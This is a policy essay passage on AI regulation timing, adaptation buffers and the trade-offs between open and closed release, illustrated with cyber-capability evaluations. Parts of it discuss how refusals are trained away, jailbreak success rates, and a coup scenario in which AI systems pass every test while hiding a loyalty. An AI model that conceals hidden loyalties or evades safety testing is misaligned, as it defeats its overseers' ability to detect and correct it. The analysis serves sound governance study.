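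Rules that take effect at a threshold need a measure that stays valid. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. If software keeps improving tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model trained two years later with a hundredth as many calculations could be equally capable but fall below the threshold. The Commission can update the threshold, but someone has to notice that it is out of date and act. Testing capabilities directly avoids this problem, but capabilities can also be hard to test. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its older set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

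Legislators can also add a sunset clause to a law, so that it expires on a set date unless they renew it. This forces a review, though the review can become a formality. Congress put an expiry date on several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act and made most of them permanent in 2006. Firms also dislike investing under rules that may expire, and each renewal gives lobbyists a new chance to weaken the rules.

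In a regulatory sandbox, a few firms test a product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. This follows Collingridge's advice, because ending a trial is much easier than withdrawing a product from a whole country. But a trial with 500 customers can't show what happens to hiring, prices or crime when 50 million people use the same tool.

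### Slowing the technology

The remaining option is to lengthen d. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society could catch up (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). OpenAI then proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

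On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the text. The signatories want the US government to support work with other countries on technical means and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and a few days later Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324.

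One early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10% of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory (about 2%). Most employees did not sign, but Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist did. People with that much influence over their companies were asking a government for help because of the problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. A laboratory that slows alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that keep advancing. None would fall behind if they all slowed together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law, and American firms would want proof that Chinese ones were doing the same.

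Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger and doubted that "security measures" or "oversight" could contain machines that improve themselves. Others feared that any system for slowing AI would turn into international tyranny. Mowshowitz replied that governments and companies must build such systems before they need them, because an emergency would leave time only for cruder ones.

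With a four-month doubling time and a 36-month response, a one-year halt would cut growth over the response period from 512 times to 64, but only if legislators and regulators kept working through the halt. Europe has given itself a similar interval by postponing its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Its standards bodies now have 16 more months to finish the work they could not complete in time for the original date.

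## Dangerous capabilities: whether to restrict them or spread them

Even if frontier development slowed, society would still have to decide who should have the capabilities AI systems already have. A model that finds security flaws in software can help the firm that wrote the software fix them, or help a thief break in. Each way of releasing or withholding such a model favours different people.

### From a new capability to a power cut

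Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and further damage follows. Restricting the capability targets the first two steps, and adaptation targets the other three. The table follows one of their examples, in which a terrorist group uses AI to attack vital infrastructure, here a city's electricity supply.

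| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find flaws in the grid's software | The company leaves the ability out, or trains the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | People outside the company get the model | The company releases it in stages, or only through its own service |
| Use | The group tries to break into the grid | Avoidance: treaties that help police catch attackers abroad, early detection of intruders |
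| Initial harm | The power fails | Defence: operators use AI to find and repair flaws first, and warn each other |
| Impact | Hospitals go dark and patients die | Remedy: backup generators, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

Bernardi and colleagues expect the measures in the first two rows to weaken over time, partly because training is getting cheaper. In 2022 Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what OpenAI's training had cost two years earlier. A rule for everyone able to build such a model would eventually cover small firms and perhaps private citizens. Safeguards can also be missing or removed. Mistral has published some model weights without any, and small teams with access to a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did online a week after Meta offered the model to researchers.

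Limits on dangerous capabilities also block good uses. A model that knows no virology can't help a terrorist spread a disease or a doctor fight one.

The later steps can prevent much of the damage even when the limits fail. Suppose groups would attempt 100 attacks a year, each causing £10 million of damage, for a total of £1 billion. If the threat of arrest deters 40 of them, operators stop 80% of the rest, and backup power halves the damage from each success, the yearly loss is 12 × £5 million, or £60 million. If a new open-weight model then triples the number of attempts, the loss rises to £180 million, still far below the £3 billion that 300 attacks would cause without these steps. In practice the steps can fail together, for instance if an attack also cuts the network on which operators share warnings.

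Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't judge their merits. They also note that people often respond late to a danger they understand. Measures against smoking, for example, came decades after the evidence. Using the framework therefore requires an estimate of how long defenders have.

### The adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, offers a way to make that estimate. Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can monitor the frontier because only a few companies with enormous data centres operate there. But a fixed capability needs less and less computing power until it can run on a gaming computer, often within a couple of years.

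Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions on AI that could be misused would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would instead make the most of the adaptation buffer, the period after a dangerous capability first exists and before it is widely available. In that time, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, pay for new security tools built on the strongest models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. The defenders' margin is

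margin = follower lag + head start − time the defences take

The head start is how many months defenders begin work before the capability appears, and it is negative if they begin afterwards. If the follower lag is 6 months and defences take 4, defenders who start on the day the capability appears finish 2 months early. If the lag is 3 months, they finish a month late. The next table assumes defences take 4 months.

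| Follower lag | Defenders start 2 months early | Start on the day | Start 1 month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 8 to spare | 6 to spare | 5 to spare |
| 6 months | 4 to spare | 2 to spare | 1 to spare |
| 4 months | 2 to spare | none to spare | 1 month late |
| 3 months | 1 to spare | 1 month late | 2 months late |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this lag for computer security. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time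 to prepare. If the gap is four months, defences that take four months to put in place will be ready only when open-weight models catch up.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release and by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. In the table, starting preparations two months early helps as much as two extra months of lag, and it keeps nothing from legitimate users. But a forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. In early 2025, Toner thought the evidence was already clear enough to start preparing for models that help novices make known pathogens.

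The formula treats defence as a single event, but organisations install defences at very different speeds. Suppose half of a software supplier's customers install a repair within a month, 90% within four months and all within a year. With a lag of 6 months, 90% of customers are safe with at least 2 months to spare, but some of the others stay exposed for up to 6 months, and an attacker who can easily try every customer will find them.

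The buffer is also shorter than the lag if attackers can misuse the closed model itself. Toner adds that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous, that several threats could arrive at once, and that the strategy does little about AI systems escaping their makers' control.

### Computer security as the test case

AISI's estimates of how fast models were improving at cyberattacks went out of date within months. In November 2025 it estimated that their abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Two more models then substantially exceeded the faster trend, but AISI could not tell whether the trend had changed.

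The two models were Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview's largest improvement was in attacks that take many steps. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

AISI responded by building harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, without human help.

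Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

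Real attackers would have a harder time, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But open-weight models can also run without safeguards. If they stay four to seven months behind, one that can do the same should appear between about April and July 2027, or earlier if the lag is counted from the day OpenAI first had such a model. AISI needed five months just to build the test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the network's design, responded on the same day with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

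### What defenders did with their time

In April, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by first opening Mythos Preview to only about 50 companies, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an initiative of more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

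By early November, large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Officials had seen no matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is the best evidence that the buffer worked, though nobody has shown how many of the repairs came from the early-access programmes.

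GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. Epoch AI reports that sceptics see the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch as a sign that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger. The quiet summer could also mean that defenders used the time well or that attackers were slow to learn. The comparison does show that one company's restraint gains little time when a rival has a similar model the same month.

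The buffer faced a harder test in October with PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and its developers published emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs.

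By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. The months-long buffer on the capability worked, because friendly researchers found the flaws first. The buffer on the flaws lasted only days, because once attackers know that a flaw exists they can look for it too. Websites that updated at once were safe, and some large ones gained time by going partly offline, but a small shop that hadn't heard about the flaws could do neither.

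In November the buffer failed for organisations that had left old weaknesses unfixed. On the 24th, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software meant for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These organisations had already had ample time to fix the weaknesses, so a longer follower lag might have delayed the attacks without making anyone safer.

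Time alone may not be enough for defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, says they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target computer, but a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems risks losing its patient records, so somebody has to approve the change and take the blame if it goes wrong. AI can speed up the technical part of a defence without speeding up the approval.

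In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an open letter predicted more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, within months, and urged organisations to use what they called the "defenders' window". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) also reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack. The danger in that case came from OpenAI's own agents, and a head start for defenders gives no protection against people or systems that already have the capability.

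### A secret held by two companies

Anthropic's handling of two cryptographic discoveries shows how quickly its judgement about disclosure changed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publication helped other researchers at little risk.

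On 5 December, after telling the US government, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and would not say when they had made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The Record reported that Britain's cyber agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

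This is the buffer Toner describes, with the time the models were kept private added to the time followers need to catch up. Defenders started work before outsiders could use the capability, and they already have a remedy in post-quantum cryptography. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the US government's call to move faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

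It is too early to call it a success. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests a third could. If a rival is six months behind and a bank needs three years to replace its systems, the bank will be two and a half years late. Later repairs also won't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and can read once a method becomes available. Secrecy gives well-resourced companies time but leaves everyone else with little information about which systems to replace first.

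### Leaving hacking out of the training data

To make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro safer, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

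The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 48 points, and it would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain. The most likely reason is that breaking into software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so a developer who removed all of that knowledge would have a poor programming assistant.

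Anyone can now download the weights and train the missing material back in, if they have it and can pay for the computing. Bernardi and colleagues note that some safeguards are harder to undo than others, including methods that make a model forget a subject. Moonshot's approach is therefore better than publishing a capable model whose only safeguard is training to refuse, and much better than publishing one with no safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyberattack and biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

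### Who is left holding the capability

Restricting a dangerous capability still leaves it with someone, usually a company and the government that supervises it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such control could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, who can refuse. The August 1991 coup attempt by Soviet officials in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building.

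Advanced AI could remove the need for helpers in seizing power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could build systems that pass every test but have a hidden loyalty, which they act on after the army installs them. Or a few senior people could use their sole access to a system far better than any human at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power until nobody could stop them. All of this would be much faster than wage earners' gradual loss of influence.

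Nobody has staged such a coup, and today's systems could not replace an army. The concern about sole access is closer to the present. Anthropic and OpenAI hold attacks on widely used cryptography that outsiders can't examine. Both companies reported the attacks quickly and are helping to remove the weakness, as a careful holder should. But most people have to take their word for it, and an unscrupulous holder could have stayed silent. Keeping the attacks secret protects a bank until it has replaced its systems, but it also prevents the public from checking on the companies.

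Supporters of open models see openness as the remedy because, if anyone can run a strong model, no company can cut off its users, and outside researchers can look for faults or hidden loyalties. Bernardi and colleagues add that openness stimulates innovation, spreads decisions among more people and reduces the market power of large developers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can modify such models for their own needs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a related case for resilience, which spreads defences across society. It argues that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint", so one leak can defeat it.

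Open weights do less to spread power than this suggests, because running a model takes chips. Suppose a company with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips and a rival with 17,000 both have the same model. The company can run a hundred times as many copies, test a hundred times as many plans and pay for them all from its sales. Publishing the weights ends the company's monopoly on knowledge of the model but not its advantage in computing power. Rivals also get no access to models that the company never releases.

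### Release can't be undone

Opponents of open release reply that nobody can take back published weights, whereas a company that withholds a model today can still publish it next year. People have already used open models to make sexual images of others without their consent and images of child abuse, and the developers could not switch those models off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom states this concern in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it has been drawn. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made atomic bombs at home from ordinary materials. Governments could not have controlled the materials, and among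 billions of people somebody would have used the bomb.

The danger depends on how many people can use a capability and how much harm each can do. Suppose one person in a million would cause mass death given the chance, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If engineers resemble everyone else, there is about a 1% chance that a group of 10,000 vetted engineers includes such a person, whereas a capability open to everybody would be available to all 8,000. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, but even if the true rate were much lower, some people would still be willing to cause mass death.

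Bostrom's possible remedies include restricting the technology, reducing the number of people with destructive motives, very effective policing of individuals, and much stronger global government. The last two would put great power in few hands, and Bostrom recognises that a tyrant could use it. A world that adopted them to stop a lone terrorist would be easier for a small group to capture with AI. Davidson and colleagues also warn of irreversible harm, since a regime with an AI army might never fall. Delaying the release of a dangerous capability therefore keeps the choice open only if those who hold it don't use the time to entrench themselves.

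Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) suggests that sharing research and software is mostly beneficial in the short term. Later on, it could bring rivals so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. A leader that is a year ahead can spend six months on extra tests and stay in front, but one that is two months ahead can't. Openness also makes it less likely that one small group keeps all the benefits. Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and long run, and developers can share those without publishing weights.

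How much to restrict a dangerous capability depends largely on how easily defenders can repair the damage. Programmers can write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine needs factories and people to give the injections, and even the Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months. If an open model matched the frontier in biology after four to seven months, a vaccine begun when the frontier model appeared would, on that timetable, arrive four to seven months after the open model. Toner suggests defences that don't depend on knowing the disease, such as stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that act against many viruses. These would shorten the delay, but the case for restriction is still much stronger in biology than in computer security.

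### Between closed and open

Most proposals fall between keeping a model secret and publishing it, and each moves some risk from one group to another.

| Proposal | Risk it reduces | Risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Attackers get the ability before defenders are ready | The developer and its first customers gain a lead over everyone else |
| Access by role, such as vetted security staff | Strangers misuse the model | Small defenders are left out, and the company decides who is trustworthy |
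| Stricter limits on suspicious accounts | Known or likely criminals misuse the model | Companies watch their users more closely and wrongly refuse some of them |
| Government oversight of developers | A company misuses or hides a capability | Officials gain a hold on the capability themselves |
| Open release | A few companies control the ability | Misuse that nobody can stop by withdrawing the model |

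Staged release lets a developer watch what the first users do, which gives the public some evidence before the risk is widespread. It relies on the developer to choose those users fairly. Anthropic's first 50 companies could repair software that millions of people use, which is a good reason to choose them, but they also got to use one of the strongest models in the world before their competitors.

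Granting access by role requires telling honest applicants from dishonest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an unrestricted security model, and 100 of them are criminals while the rest are defenders. If the screening rejects 90% of the criminals and 5% of the defenders, it admits 10 criminals and turns away 495 defenders. One of those 10 could resell access, a problem the NCSC already sees with closed models. Tighter screening would admit fewer criminals but turn away more defenders, and the smallest organisations would probably find it hardest to prove who they are.

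For accounts without special access, protection against misuse depends on the model's refusals. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a set of tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones are easier to spot. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it judges to be high-risk and looks at more of their activity. It can do this only while the model runs on its own computers, and this control is the main practical advantage of closed models over open ones.

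Oversight of developers is the only proposal in the table aimed mainly at those who hold a capability. Davidson and colleagues would have companies train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders test the systems for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest systems among several parties. They would also have governments buy AI for essential services from more than one supplier, so that no single company could control all those services. Bernardi and colleagues want outside testers to inform release decisions and the law to protect staff who report problems.

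Oversight can also strengthen the government that carries it out. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to reveal and when, but other countries had no such say. A head of government who planned to abuse the technology would welcome an office that sees every model first. Abuse would be harder if the work were divided, for example if a legislature, a court and an agency abroad each received the test results. But the capability could leak from any additional recipient, so test results are safer to share than the models or methods behind them.

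A developer could also promise to publish its weights after a fixed delay, which would give defenders early access without letting the developer keep the capability to itself permanently. If the delay is twelve months and defences take four months to build, defenders have eight months to spare. If another company publishes a comparable model after five months, they have only one month.
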